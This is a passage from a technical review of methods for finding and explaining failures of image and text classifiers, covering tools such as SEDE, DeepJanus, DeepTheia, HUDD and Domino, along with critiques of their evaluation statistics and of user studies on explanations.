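|---|---|---|
| Head direction, simpler simulator | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% |
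| Head direction, more detailed simulator | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% |
| Points on the face | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% |

The drop was statistically significant for 25 of the 26 groups of failures, and 21 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. The rules therefore predict failures on new simulated faces, some of them very well.

SEDE's rules are less reliable as a list of causes. SEDE adds the range of every setting that the rule-learning program left out, even if the failing and successful faces share that range. If all the faces in a group look upwards, the rule will include looking upwards, whether or not it contributes to the failures. A tester could find out which conditions contribute by removing one at a time and measuring whether the accuracy recovers.

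In 20 of the 26 groups, at least a quarter of the settings varied less than half as much among SEDE's faces as among random ones. Fahmy and colleagues conclude that these failures require a combination of settings. That may be true, but a search that stays close to one group of photographs would probably also narrow the range of some settings that don't contribute to the failures.

### From renderings to photographs

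Editing a scene in a simulator shows what affects a network's predictions on simulated images. Leclerc and colleagues tested whether such findings carry over to real objects. For each object, they chose five renderings that the network had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified, then rebuilt the scenes in a real room and photographed them. In 85% of cases, the network was either correct on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer, whose reflections are hard to reproduce.

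These were favourable conditions, since the researchers had an accurate 3D model of the room and positioned each object to match the rendering. In the SEDE study, the network that locates points on the face had an accuracy of 43% on simulated faces and 80% on photographs. The network for head direction, which used the simpler simulator, had an accuracy of 87% on simulated faces and 52% on photographs, although the photographs all showed one person. A setting that causes failures in one kind of image could have a much smaller effect in the other.

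A simulator also can't vary a property it doesn't include. SEDE found no failing faces for one group of photographs, possibly because the failures involved jewellery, which the simulator can't draw.

### Similar inputs with different results

DeepJanus, the test generator that Zohdinasab and colleagues compared with DeepHyperion, searches directly for pairs of similar inputs of which one passes and one fails. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, call the set of these pairs the frontier of behaviours. The tool makes two copies of an input that the system handles correctly and alters one of them. It then keeps altering one or the other, guided by a score that it tries to minimise:

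score = e₁ × e₂ if the product is positive, otherwise −1

Here e₁ and e₂ are the fitness values of the two inputs, calculated as in DeepHyperion, so a negative value means a failure. If the values for two digits are 0.30 and 0.10, the score is 0.03. If an alteration lowers the second value to −0.05, the network is right about one input and wrong about the other, so the product is negative and the pair gets the best score, −1. A second score rewards pairs whose inputs are close to each other but far from the pairs already found.

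Such a pair reveals a defect in the network only if people still see the original digit when the network changes its answer. If a five is gradually bent into a six, even a good classifier has to change its answer somewhere along the way. Riccio and Tonella took 90 misclassified images from the frontier of a network with 99.11% accuracy and showed each to one person, who recognised the original digit in 69 cases. The other 21 images may be invalid inputs.

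For the same reason, the distance to the frontier gives some indication of a system's quality. Riccio and Tonella measured how far the frontier images were from a standard digit in a font that resembles handwriting, and found that the distance was greater for the accurate network than for one with 84.34% accuracy. Similarly, the well-trained driving system left its lane almost only on roads that broke road design guidelines, whereas the poorly trained one also failed on many realistic roads.

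A pair shows that something in the difference between its members changed the answer. It identifies the responsible feature only if the members differ in a single feature, which DeepJanus doesn't require. Moving a few points on the outline of a five can thicken the stroke, tilt the digit and close an opening. Suppose a thin five with an open lower curve passes and a thicker one with a closed curve fails. The tester can create the two missing combinations and run the network on all four (the results are invented):

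| | Curve open | Curve closed |
|---|---|---|
| Thin stroke | Right | Wrong |
| Thick stroke | Right | Wrong |

Closing the curve is enough to cause the failure, but thickening the stroke isn't. Ten differences would give 1,024 combinations, so testing every combination is only practical for pairs that differ in a few features.

### Editing photographs with generative models

DeepJanus needs an editable version of the input, such as the outline of a digit, and most photographs don't have one. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) introduces Mimicry, a tool that uses an image generator instead. Mimicry generates an image of one class, such as a car, and checks which other class the classifier scores highest. If that class is "truck", Mimicry generates a truck and blends the two images until the classifier scores both classes about equally.

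The generator, a StyleGAN, represents an image as a list of numbers for each of its layers. The first three layers mostly control overall shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones control colour. Mimicry mixes each layer separately:

new layer = κ × car layer + (1 − κ) × truck layer

A search chooses κ for each layer. If κ were 1 in the first layers and 0 in the last, the result would be roughly a car in the colours of the truck image.

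In tests on five image collections, from MNIST to ImageNet, Mimicry produced images closer to the point where the classifier is undecided than DeepJanus and another generator did, and people judged its images valid more often. But a layer is not an interpretable feature, since the colour layers can change the sky as well as the car, and "overall shape" could mean the length of the bonnet or the height of the roof. Weißl and colleagues also place no limit on how much the image may change, because they aim to find inputs that confuse the classifier. The result may be an image halfway between a car and a truck, and a classifier that is undecided about such an image may not be making a mistake.

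Editors based on diffusion models can follow more specific instructions. To test the correlation that Singla and colleagues found between missing buckles and errors, a tester could use one to remove the buckle from a photograph of a purse and then run the classifier on both versions. The edit would be controlled only if the strap, colour and background stayed the same. The tester has to check this because the editor may redraw parts of the image that the instruction didn't mention. Comparing the pixels outside the buckle would reveal some unwanted changes. The tester could also have the editor redraw the purse with its buckle still in place. If that changed the classifier's predictions about as often as removing the buckle did, the missing buckle would not be the explanation.

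### Edits that change other features

Even a simple edit, such as thickening a digit's strokes, affects other features. Suppose a digit is 20 pixels tall with a stroke 3 pixels thick. To double the thickness, the program moves every edge of the ink outwards by 1.5 pixels. The digit is now 23 pixels tall, and gaps of up to 3 pixels have closed because the ink spread from both sides. An open curve of a five can close this way, making the digit look like a six.

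Castro and colleagues saw this to a small degree when they trained an image generator on a mix of plain, thinned and thickened digits. The number the generator used for thickness was also related to height, because thicker digits tended to be taller.

Thinning has a different side effect. A stroke 3 pixels thick that loses 70% of its thickness is 0.9 pixels wide, too narrow to fill a whole pixel, so it turns grey when the program shrinks the image to its normal size. Errors on thinned digits could then be due to faint ink rather than narrow strokes.

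To detect such side effects, a tester can measure all the features before and after the edit and exclude pairs in which another feature changed too much. This works only for features the tester knows how to measure, and it removes some kinds of digit more than others. A thickening test would lose nearly all fives with narrow gaps, for example, so the result would apply only to the remaining fives. The tester can instead produce the side effect separately, by closing the gap or enlarging the digit without thickening the stroke. If closing the gap alone makes the model fail on the same digits, thickness is not the cause.

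### Effects that depend on another feature

A feature can strongly affect how a model classifies some inputs and have no effect on average. Suppose thickening the strokes corrects the model's errors on 20 thin fives and causes errors on 2 others, while on bold fives it corrects 2 errors and causes 20. Across all the fives, it corrects 22 errors and causes 22, so McNemar's test detects no effect. Analyzing thin and bold fives separately reveals both effects.

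Leclerc and colleagues varied an orange's size and background together. The network was usually very accurate when the orange appeared at twice its normal size, but it failed at that size against one sunny mountain background. Averaging over all backgrounds would have hidden this failure.

Interactions also make it difficult to divide failures among causes. Suppose a network misclassifies 30 fives because they are both thin and tilted, but would classify them correctly if they were only one or the other. Thickening the digits corrects all 30 errors, and so does straightening them. Each edit identifies a cause, but adding the two results would give 60 failures instead of 30. The developer would only have to fix one of the two problems.

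To find interactions between features, a tester has to apply every combination of the edits to each input. Three features with two values each require eight versions. This takes little time for digits, but the more detailed of the two simulators in the SEDE study needs 100 seconds to generate a face, so eight versions of 500 faces would take about 111 hours.

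## Features extracted by machine

Experts could use formulas to measure the boldness of a digit or the sharpest bend in a road, but Zohdinasab writes in her thesis that they could not define features for the photographs in ImageNet. People can annotate photographs by hand, as they did for ImageNet-X, but a search that generates new images needs feature values for each image immediately.

One solution is to let a neural network supply the axes of the feature map, as the tool DeepTheia does. Another is to drop the axes, group failures that look alike, and then describe each group.

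### How DeepTheia builds a map

Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2026), in *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search*, describe DeepTheia, which builds a map in four steps:

1. It runs an image through a network and records the activations of a late layer, which form a long list of numbers. The network can be the one under test or VGG16, an older convolutional network that learned to recognise ImageNet photographs.
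2. It reduces the list to two numbers by principal component analysis. This method finds the direction in which the activations of the training images vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation. An image's position along these directions gives its two feature values.
3. It divides each direction into 25 intervals, which makes a grid of 625 cells.
4. It fills the grid by illumination search, with the same fitness function that DeepHyperion uses for digits.

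For digits, DeepTheia creates new images by moving points on the outline, as DeepHyperion does. Photographs have no editable outline, so it uses Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that Zohdinasab and colleagues trained further on photographs of the relevant class. The model receives a photograph and a prompt such as "A photo of pizza, best quality, extremely detailed", and returns a variation of the photograph. The prompt cannot guarantee that the label stays correct, though the researchers write that it does, so some of the failures may come from invalid inputs.

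The search ran ten times on images of the digit five from MNIST, for an hour each time, and ten times on each of two ImageNet classes, pizza and teddy, for three hours each time. The MNIST runs started from 800 test images, and the ImageNet runs started from 100 training images.

The axes of these maps are not interpretable features, because each is a weighted sum of many activations and a one-unit increase has no known visual meaning. Principal component analysis also doesn't use any information about whether the model fails. If 2% of fives have a closed loop and the network misclassifies most of them, the loop adds little to the variation between fives, so it may not show up on either axis.

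### Cell impurity

To compare maps, Zohdinasab and colleagues measure how well the cells separate failures from successes. If p is the share of a cell's images on which the model fails, then:

impurity = 1 − (p² + (1 − p)²)

A cell with nine correct answers and one wrong one has an impurity of 1 − (0.01 + 0.81) = 0.18. This is the probability that two images drawn at random from the cell, with replacement, give one success and one failure. The impurity is 0 if all the images have the same result and 0.5 if half of them fail. The average cell impurity is the mean over all cells that contain at least one image.

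The table gives this average for existing images (the MNIST test set and the ImageNet training set) and for generated ones:

| Images | Source of the axes | Impurity, existing images | Impurity, generated images | Cells filled by generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fives | Experts: rotation and boldness | 0.007 | 0.031 | 289 |
| Fives | Experts: boldness and discontinuity | 0.006 | 0.070 | 269 |
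| Fives | Experts: rotation and discontinuity | 0.005 | 0.083 | 279 |
| Fives | Tested network | 0.004 | 0.028 | 263 |
| Fives | VGG16 | 0.008 | 0.052 | 346 |
| Fives | Deliberately weak network | 0.196 | 0.169 | 357 |
| Pizza | Tested network | 0.048 | 0.021 | 146 |
| Pizza | VGG16 | 0.039 | 0.011 | 185 |
| Teddy | Tested network | 0.100 | 0.061 | 164 |
| Teddy | VGG16 | 0.052 | 0.047 | 159 |

Zohdinasab and colleagues summarise these results as an impurity below 0.04 and more than 200 filled cells. Of the seven generated maps with extracted features, only the map of fives with axes from the tested network meets both conditions.

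On generated fives, the extracted features did better than two of the three expert pairs but did not clearly beat the third, rotation and boldness. VGG16's features had an impurity of 0.052, compared with 0.031 for that pair. Zohdinasab and colleagues call these results comparable because the difference was not statistically significant. But the results varied between runs by only about 0.007 and 0.005, respectively. If these figures are standard deviations over ten runs, the two sets of results would hardly overlap, and rotation and boldness would be the better features.

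The low impurity with axes from the tested network is partly circular. The network calculates its answer from the last layer before the output. A five that it misclassifies as a three will tend to have activations like those of a three, so the map sorts images partly by the network's answer. The car's average distance from the lane centre is circular in a similar way. VGG16's features don't have this problem on the digit maps, because VGG16 has no part in the tested network's answers.

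### How low impurity would be by chance

An accurate model produces low impurity even on a map with meaningless axes. If it fails on 1% of images and the axes are unrelated to the failures, every large cell has a failure probability of about 0.01, and the impurity is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.02. Small cells reduce it further. In cells with n images each, the expected value is:

expected impurity = 2p(1 − p) × (1 − 1/n)

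With two images per cell, this gives 0.01, and with one image it gives 0, because a cell with only one image cannot be mixed. A tester could therefore reduce the impurity of any map to zero by making the grid so fine that every image had its own cell. This would also increase the number of filled cells, the other measure in the table.

This makes the figures for existing fives almost uninformative. The tested network was 99.11% accurate, so it probably misclassified about 8 of the 892 fives in the test set. A misclassified five that shares a cell with one correctly classified five adds 0.5/225, or about 0.002, to the average of a map with 225 filled cells. If it sits in a cell by itself, it adds nothing. The positions of two images could therefore account for the whole difference between 0.004 and 0.008.

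On ImageNet, Zohdinasab and colleagues found that about 40% of the filled cells held a single image. The share was similar for both sources of axes, so it doesn't favour either one, but it makes all the values look better. If these cells score zero automatically, the average for the remaining cells is the overall average divided by 0.6. For teddies with axes from the tested network, that gives 0.10 instead of 0.06.

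Zohdinasab and colleagues attribute the high impurity in the weak network's row, 0.196, to poor features. They trained this network with a learning rate a thousand times lower, which reduced its accuracy to 88.12%. The row must show the weak network's own failures, which are far more common than the accurate network's. The accurate network's eight failures can add at most 0.5 each, so sorting them by the weak network's features would give an impurity of at most 8 × 0.5 divided by 278 filled cells, or 0.014.

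With a failure rate of 11.88%, meaningless axes would give an impurity of 0.21 in large cells. The reported 0.196 is close to this, so the features may be poor, but most of the increase in impurity over the accurate network would occur with any features. The comparison with chance is approximate because small cells would lower the chance value, and fives may be harder for the weak network than other digits.

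A tester could separate the two explanations by sorting the accurate network's failures with the weak network's features. To find the impurity expected by chance for any map, the tester could keep every image in its cell, shuffle the "success" and "failure" labels among the images many times, and calculate the impurity each time. Features are informative if the real impurity is lower than nearly all the values from shuffled labels.

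### Images that look alike

Zohdinasab and colleagues also asked online workers whether the images in a cell belong together. Each question showed two groups of four images, one from a single cell and the other from cells at least nine steps apart. The workers chose the group with the more similar images or said there was no difference. They completed 40 questionnaires for digits and 40 for photographs, with ten questions each.

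For both kinds of image, 78.25% of the answers favoured the group from one cell. The group from distant cells got 4% of the answers for digits and 8.75% for photographs. (The three shares for digits add up to 100.75%, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

The maps therefore keep similar images together. This was fairly easy to show, because the study used images from distant cells for comparison, and these differ more than randomly chosen ones would. The study also did not compare DeepTheia's cells with cells based on expert features, such as a cell of thin, broken fives, so it is unclear which kind people find more uniform.

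The abstract of the 2026 article goes further and claims that DeepTheia groups failures in a way "understandable to humans" in over 78% of cases. The workers judged similarity but were not asked to name what the images shared or to explain a failure. Zohdinasab's thesis reports the same study under the heading of understandability, which the article changes to the more accurate "cohesiveness".

Suppose a high-failure cell contains fives that are thin, lean to the left and have a long top bar. People would agree that they look alike, but any or none of the three properties could be causing the failures. A tester would need controlled edits to find out, and could at least start with the properties named on the axes.

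*TopoMap* (2025) presents another fully automatic alternative to expert features. It uses a network to imitate people's ability to tell inputs apart. Judging similarity this way could take much less human effort, but a cell that passed such a similarity test would still have no name.

### Retraining on generated failures

Zohdinasab and colleagues then tested whether the failures DeepTheia generated can improve the model. They split the failures in half, added one half to the training data, trained the model for a few more rounds and tested it on the other half. Before this extra training, the model's accuracy on that other half was 0%, because all of its inputs were failures.

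| Model and source of the axes | Original test set, before | Original test set, after | Generated failures, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, tested network | 99.25% | 99.27% | 99.59% |
| Digits, VGG16 | 99.25% | 99.27% | 99.96% |
| Pizza, tested network | 79.17% | 76.73% | 51.16% |
| Pizza, VGG16 | 79.22% | 76.58% | 63.33% |

The near-perfect results for digits probably overstate what the network learned. The training and test halves come from the same search, which creates images by making small changes to earlier ones, so many test images may be near-copies of training images. Every generated image also has the label "five". The network could have learned to label any odd-looking digit "five", which would raise its score on these images without helping it recognise distorted digits in general. A test on distorted threes and sixes would show whether this happened.

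Retraining the photograph classifier lowered its accuracy on the original test set by about 2.5 percentage points, while repeated runs differed by only a few hundredths of a point. Zohdinasab and colleagues nevertheless report no significant drop. To keep the classes balanced, they added as many photographs from each of the other 999 classes as there were generated pizzas. If that number was ten, about 40,000 photographs remained for testing, and the drop would mean about 1,000 more errors. The gain on generated pizzas varied widely, with a spread of 17 to 28 points between runs.

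The retraining procedure is a more likely cause of the drop than DeepTheia's images. As a baseline, Zohdinasab and colleagues retrained the model on ten pizza images that ordinary Stable Diffusion generated from a simple prompt, without search. Accuracy on the original test set fell by the same amount, from 79.19% to 76.68%.

The other baseline result is hard to interpret. The article gives the accuracy on the baseline's own generated images as 0.58 before retraining and 0.66 afterwards, in a table where the other values are percentages. If these figures are also percentages, the model misclassified over 99% of the images. Yet the article attributes the small improvement to simple prompts producing images that are easy to classify.

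The reported 0.58% and 0.66% may be fractions, meaning 58% and 66%. If Zohdinasab and colleagues halved the ten images as before, each test set had five images, so the accuracy in a single run could only be a multiple of 20%. An average of 0.58% with a spread of 0.16 would then be practically impossible, but an average of 58% with a spread of 16 points would be possible. However, 58% is low for easy images, and eight points is more than the minimal improvement the text describes.

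The comparison does not show which images are better for retraining, because each retrained model was tested on a different set of images. A fair comparison would test both models on the same new photographs of pizzas, preferably real ones.

### Grouping failures by their heatmaps

Slice discovery tools such as HUDD don't need a map. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues developed HUDD with a supplier of car sensors (*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, 2020). HUDD starts from the images that a network got wrong and calculates a heatmap for each layer, showing how much each unit contributed to the answer. It then places every image in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. According to *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), HUDD repeats the grouping for every layer.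 SEDE, which derives rules for when a driver monitor fails, starts from this kind of grouping.

An engineer looks at about five images from each group and tries to name what the images have in common. For a network that detects the direction of a driver's gaze, HUDD sorted 5,371 failures into 16 groups, so the engineer would inspect about 80 images instead of thousands.

*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents SAFE, which works without access to the tested network's internals. SAFE extracts image features with VGG16, reduces them to 256 numbers by principal component analysis and groups images that lie in the same dense region. A region counts as dense only if an image there has a minimum number of close neighbours, which was nine in one example. Rare failures can matter a great deal in a car, but a cause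 that produced only five failures could not form its own group in that example.

Most of the test images came from simulators, which record settings such as the angle of the head. Fahmy and colleagues used these settings to check how uniform the groups were:

variance reduction = 1 − variance within the group / variance among all failures

If the head angle has a variance of 400 among all failures and 40 within a group, the reduction is 0.9. The table shows the share of groups in which at least one setting reached 0.9 (SAFE's figures are medians over repeated runs, except for facial landmarks):

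| Network | HUDD: groups | HUDD: share reaching 0.9 | SAFE: groups | SAFE: share reaching 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 16 | 93% | 25 | 100% |
| Drowsiness | 14 | 29% | 26 | 100% |
| Head direction | 17 | 82% | 24 | 90% |
| Facial landmarks | 71 | 85% | 64 | 90% |

SAFE's groups were more uniform, especially for drowsiness, partly because it divided the failures into nearly twice as many groups. For 822 failures of a network that detects eyeglasses in real photographs, SAFE found only two groups, while HUDD found 14 for a similar number of failures. Two groups are quick to inspect but could easily combine several causes.

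A property shared by a group of failures may not be their cause. HUDD and SAFE group only failures, so they cannot show whether the property is equally common among successes. For example, dim light in 80% of a group's images does not explain the failures if the light is also dim in 80% of the images that the network gets right.

Fahmy and colleagues listed values they expected to be difficult, such as a gaze on the border between two directions. They counted a group as explained if a setting with at least 50% less variance averaged close to one of these values. This was true of 13 of 15 groups for gaze direction, 15 of 17 for head direction and 8 of 14 for drowsiness.

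The criterion is lenient for gaze angles. Each of the eight directions covers 45°, and an angle counts as "close" to a border if it is within a quarter of that range, or 11.25°. Half of all angles are that close, so a group's average angle would qualify half the time by chance. Thirteen of 15 is still better than chance for this setting alone, but each group could also qualify on other settings. The abstract's claim that HUDD identified "all the distinct root causes" therefore goes beyond the evidence.

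HUDD also uses its groups to choose images for retraining. It picks the images most similar to past failures from a large unlabelled pool, and people label only these. Retraining raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but most of the improvement came from having more training images of any kind. The 30-point gain was for the network that locates facial landmarks, and labelling the same number of randomly chosen images raised that network's accuracy by 29 points. Across six networks, HUDD's advantage over the better of two random baselines was only 0.3 to 2.1 points.

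### Finding a name for a group

HUDD and SAFE require an engineer to do the naming, but Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automates it. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that convert images and text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for an image and a description that fits it.

Domino groups images by three things: their CLIP numbers, their correct labels and the tested model's predictions. It assumes that every image belongs to one hidden group, and fits the groups so that they make the observed data as likely as possible. The contribution of a group to an image's likelihood is:

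P(group) × P(CLIP numbers | group) × P(label | group)^γ × P(prediction | group)^γ

In Domino, the weight γ controls how much errors affect the grouping. At γ = 0, Domino groups images only by what they look like. A higher value favours groups with the same kind of error, even if the images look less alike.

To describe a group, Domino averages its CLIP numbers and subtracts the average for the most common class in the group. It then compares the difference with thousands of candidate phrases. Suppose CLIP used only two numbers, one for how bird-like an image is and one for how much water it shows. A model fails on a group of birds with an average of (0.8, 0.6), while the average for all birds is (0.8, 0.2). The difference is (0, 0.4). Domino multiplies it by the numbers for each phrase and adds up the results:

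- "water" (0.1, 0.9): 0 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
- "bird" (0.9, 0.3): 0 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

Domino would select "water". Without the subtraction, it would select "bird", which scores higher (0.90 to 0.62), and the developer would learn nothing new. Domino can only select from the phrases it is given, so if the problem is a reflection on the water and no phrase mentions reflections, it will still return the best match on its list.

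### Planted failures

With real failures, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a tool has found it. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore created 1,235 test cases with failures they had planted themselves, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted three kinds:

- In a rare slice, one type of image makes up only 1% to 10% of its class in the data.
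- In a correlation slice, the class occurs together with another property, such as collapsed lungs with the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. The model can learn to look for the drain and miss patients without one.
- In a slice with noisy labels, some of the labels are wrong.

For some cases they trained real models on these data. For others they simulated a model's predictions and scattered the remaining errors at random, so that no other meaningful group of failures was likely to exist. Each tool formed its groups on one set of images and applied them to another, which also tested whether the groups carry over.

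The main score is the share of a group's ten highest-ranked images that belong to the planted slice. It doesn't measure how much of the slice the tool found, so a group with only ten of the slice's 500 images can score as well as a group with all of them.

Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, while no earlier method recovered more than 23%. For photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice. The right name was among its top ten phrases in about half of cases. A developer using Domino on a new model should therefore expect it to miss many problems and treat its descriptions as suggestions.

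A simple baseline that divided images by their correct and predicted labels did better than Domino on correlation slices in photographs. The X-ray example helps explain why. If the model relies on chest drains, most of the collapsed lungs it misses will be in patients without drains, so the group "collapsed lung, predicted healthy" already matches the slice closely.

The benchmark also provides evidence about the choice DeepTheia offers between the tested network and an external one. When Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced CLIP with the tested model's own activations, the score for photographs fell by nearly 15 percentage points. The drop was much smaller for correlation slices, probably because a model that relies on a property has to represent it. But if a model fails on night photographs because it hardly saw any in training, its activations may not separate night from day. An external network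 is better for finding such failures.

Planted failures have an important advantage over the other evidence here, because their designers know what caused them. But every planted slice is defined by labels that the dataset already contained. Real failures may depend on combinations that nobody has labelled, and tools could be much worse at finding those.

Some attempts to plant failures also didn't work. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) re-examines the 886 cases in the benchmark's public version and reports that the model was more accurate on several slices than it was overall. A tool that correctly passed over such a slice would lose points. The paper therefore keeps only the worst slice in each case.

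### Descriptions from language models

Newer tools use language models to write descriptions instead of choosing them from a list. *VISLIX* (2025), which covers models that locate objects in images, argues that earlier captions describe the general scene and miss subtler errors. For a detector that overlooks pedestrians, "a busy street" may be an accurate caption for the failures, but it does little to explain them if most of the detector's successes are on busy streets too. VISLIX uses a vision-language model and a language model to write free-form summaries, and lets users search the images in ordinary language. Users still have to check the summaries against the images, because a fluent summary can be wrong.

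*CB-SLICE* (2026) compares its own method, which describes slices by named concepts, with several others. One scores a keyword by how well it fits the misclassified images and how poorly it fits the correctly classified ones, which would rule out "busy street" in the pedestrian example. Another, HiBug2, looks for combinations of attributes and normally has a vision-language model label the images first. *CB-SLICE* gives it the correct labels instead. This makes the test of the search fairer, but HiBug2 would probably do worse in practice, where the vision-language model makes mistakes.

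*GH-ESD* (2025) reverses the usual order by first having a language model propose reasons why a detector might fail, based on general knowledge and the images. A vision-language model then finds the objects each reason applies to, and a statistical test checks whether errors are more common among those objects. These reasons can involve relations between objects, such as one partly hiding another, which grouping by appearance could easily miss.

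The statistical test filters out proposed features that merely sound plausible. But a language model can propose hundreds of features, and some may pass by chance, so a tester should correct for the number tested or repeat the test on new images. A feature can also be confounded with another. For example, if partly hidden objects are smaller on average, their size may explain the failures.

GH-ESD introduces a benchmark, GESD, in which experts defined the slices from a model's actual failures instead of planting them. This avoids the artificial cases in Domino's benchmark, but the causes of the failures are no longer known. A high score on GESD means that a tool groups failures much as the experts did, and the experts may be wrong about why those failures occur.

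## What people make of feature explanations

A developer can misunderstand even a clear description of a model's failures, or believe it when it is false. Some researchers have asked people which explanations they find convincing. Others have tested whether explanations help people predict a model's answers or describe its weaknesses correctly.

In their 2023 study of misclassified fives and film reviews, Zohdinasab and colleagues first measured how differently features and heatmaps group the same failures. They then asked people to choose between the two kinds of explanation.

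### Comparing groupings with Gini similarity

Nobody can directly compare a boldness value with a heatmap, so Zohdinasab and colleagues compared the groups that each method produces. With features, the inputs in one cell of the map form a group. With heatmaps, a clustering program groups inputs whose heatmaps are similar and decides for itself how many groups to make. Gini similarity then measures how well two groupings agree. It uses the same kind of impurity formula as DeepTheia's cells, but counts the other method's groups instead of successes and failures:

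impurity of a group = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

similarity = 1 − average impurity of all groups

Here p₁ is the share of the group's inputs that the other method puts in its first group, p₂ the share it puts in its second, and so on. Suppose a map and a heatmap method sort eight fives like this:

| | Heatmap group A | Heatmap group B | Heatmap group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin cell | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Bold cell | 0 | 1 | 3 |

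The thin cell has an impurity of 0.50 and the bold cell 0.38, so the similarity is 0.56. Among the heatmap groups, A and C each come from a single cell and have an impurity of 0, while B has 0.44. Their average is 0.15, which gives a similarity of 0.85. Zohdinasab and colleagues calculate both similarities and report the higher one.

For the fives, they used boldness, discontinuity and rotation as features. For the reviews, they counted positive and negative words with a published list of opinion words, and verbs with a program that labels parts of speech. They used the number of verbs as a rough measure of the text's complexity. All three counts tend to rise with review length, so a long review can contain more negative words than a short one without being more negative. A simple word count also treats the "good" in "not good" as positive.

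The researchers built maps from every combination of one, two or three features, with five cells per axis. Average similarity to these maps was 0.65 for Integrated Gradients and 0.64 for LIME, so the researchers concluded that features and heatmaps group failures differently. Individual similarities varied widely. For digits, they ranged from 0.39, between LIME and the map of boldness and discontinuity, to 0.94, between Integrated Gradients and the map of rotation alone.

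These scores are hard to interpret because Gini similarity doesn't correct for chance and rises when one cell holds most of the inputs. A few extreme fives can stretch an axis and crowd the others into one cell. Suppose 90% of the fives share one rotation cell and the rest are spread evenly over the other four. A random group of 13 fives would have an expected impurity of 0.17, so the similarity would be 0.83 even if the heatmaps had nothing to do with rotation. Rotation scored 0.82 to 0.83 in the comparisons where the heatmap groups had about 13 fives on average, so an uneven axis could explain these scores.

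Small groups also raise the score, just as small cells lower the impurity of DeepTheia's maps. Similarity was usually higher when Zohdinasab and colleagues grouped the full heatmaps than when they first compressed each one to two numbers. The researchers suggest this is because full heatmaps retain more information about the features. But for Integrated Gradients on digits, the full heatmaps produced 44 groups, compared with about 20 for the compressed ones, so some of the increase may come from the groups being smaller. Applying the shuffling test for DeepTheia's maps to these groups would show how high each score would be by chance.

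### Which explanations people chose

Zohdinasab and colleagues then collected 48 questionnaires from software engineering researchers, 29 about digits and 19 about reviews. Each questionnaire had ten questions. A question showed one misclassified input with its feature values, its Integrated Gradients heatmap and its LIME heatmap, and asked for "a possible explanation" of the mistake. (For reviews, bar charts of the most influential words took the place of heatmaps.) The assessors could select several explanations or none:

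| Explanation | Digits | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values | 24% | 39% |
| Integrated Gradients | 30% | 66% |
| LIME | 22% | 31% |
| None | 37% | 13% |

The clearest result for digits came from an image of a five whose rounded, closed top makes it resemble a nine. Integrated Gradients, which highlighted the closed top, received 23 votes, while the feature values and LIME received 5 each. Boldness, discontinuity and rotation don't measure whether the top of a digit is closed, so the feature values could not show what the assessors saw. A map with an axis for closed loops might have done much better here.

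Integrated Gradients received more votes than features on digits only because of this one image. On the other nine images, features received 66 votes and Integrated Gradients received 64. On one of those nine, 12 people chose the feature values and only 2 chose Integrated Gradients. A majority of assessors chose the same explanation for only two of the ten digits, so the survey does not show that either kind of explanation is generally more convincing for digits.

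For reviews, Integrated Gradients received the most votes on nine of the ten questions. In one example, it highlighted the word "stupid" and got 14 votes, while the feature values, which showed more negative than positive words, got 11. The two explanations support each other here. The heatmap has the advantage of showing which words mattered, and a reader can judge a word more easily than a patch of pixels.

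Zohdinasab and colleagues call the features and Integrated Gradients "highly complementary" as explanations for digits, because assessors often chose one without the other. Assessors chose both in 24 answers, and we would expect about 21 if the two choices were unrelated. Knowing that a person chose one therefore does little to predict whether they will choose the other. This is a weaker result than finding that each explains the cases the other misses.

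### Plausible and correct explanations

The survey did not test the main advantage of a feature map, showing how often the model fails on similar inputs. Assessors saw the feature values of a single digit without the failure rates for similar digits. A boldness value of 60 explains little unless the reader knows that most fives have more ink, or that the network fails on most fives with so little ink. The heatmaps, by contrast, appeared in their usual form, so the comparison may have put features at a disadvantage.

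It also measured only how plausible the explanations were, since neither the assessors nor the researchers knew why the network had failed. Suppose a misclassified five has a gap in its stroke and an unusually long top bar. An assessor might choose discontinuity because the gap is easy to see. Controlled edits to the image could test that explanation in a way that votes can't. If closing the gap left the network's answer wrong and shortening the bar corrected it, the explanation would be plausible but false.

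People may also reject a correct explanation. Networks can rely on cues that people would never use, so a heatmap that highlights a corner that looks meaningless may accurately show what influenced the network. People made no choice in 37% of answers, so the explanations often failed to convince them, but some of the rejected ones may have been accurate.

### Predicting a model's answers

Researchers can test an explanation without relying on opinions by measuring whether it helps people predict what a model will do. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) reports such an experiment with 1,150 online participants. Each participant studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new ones, and repeated this twice. Some also saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test because they might have given the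 answers away. Another group saw heatmaps unrelated to the model, to check whether any extra picture would make people pay more attention.

In the first of three tasks, a model told huskies from wolves partly by the background. In the last round, participants without heatmaps predicted 63% of its answers, compared with 73% for those who had seen Integrated Gradients and 84% for those who had seen Grad-CAM, another heatmap method. The overall improvement was statistically significant for Grad-CAM but not for Integrated Gradients. In the second task, a model sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart. Three of the six heatmap methods, including Integrated Gradients, helped significantly.

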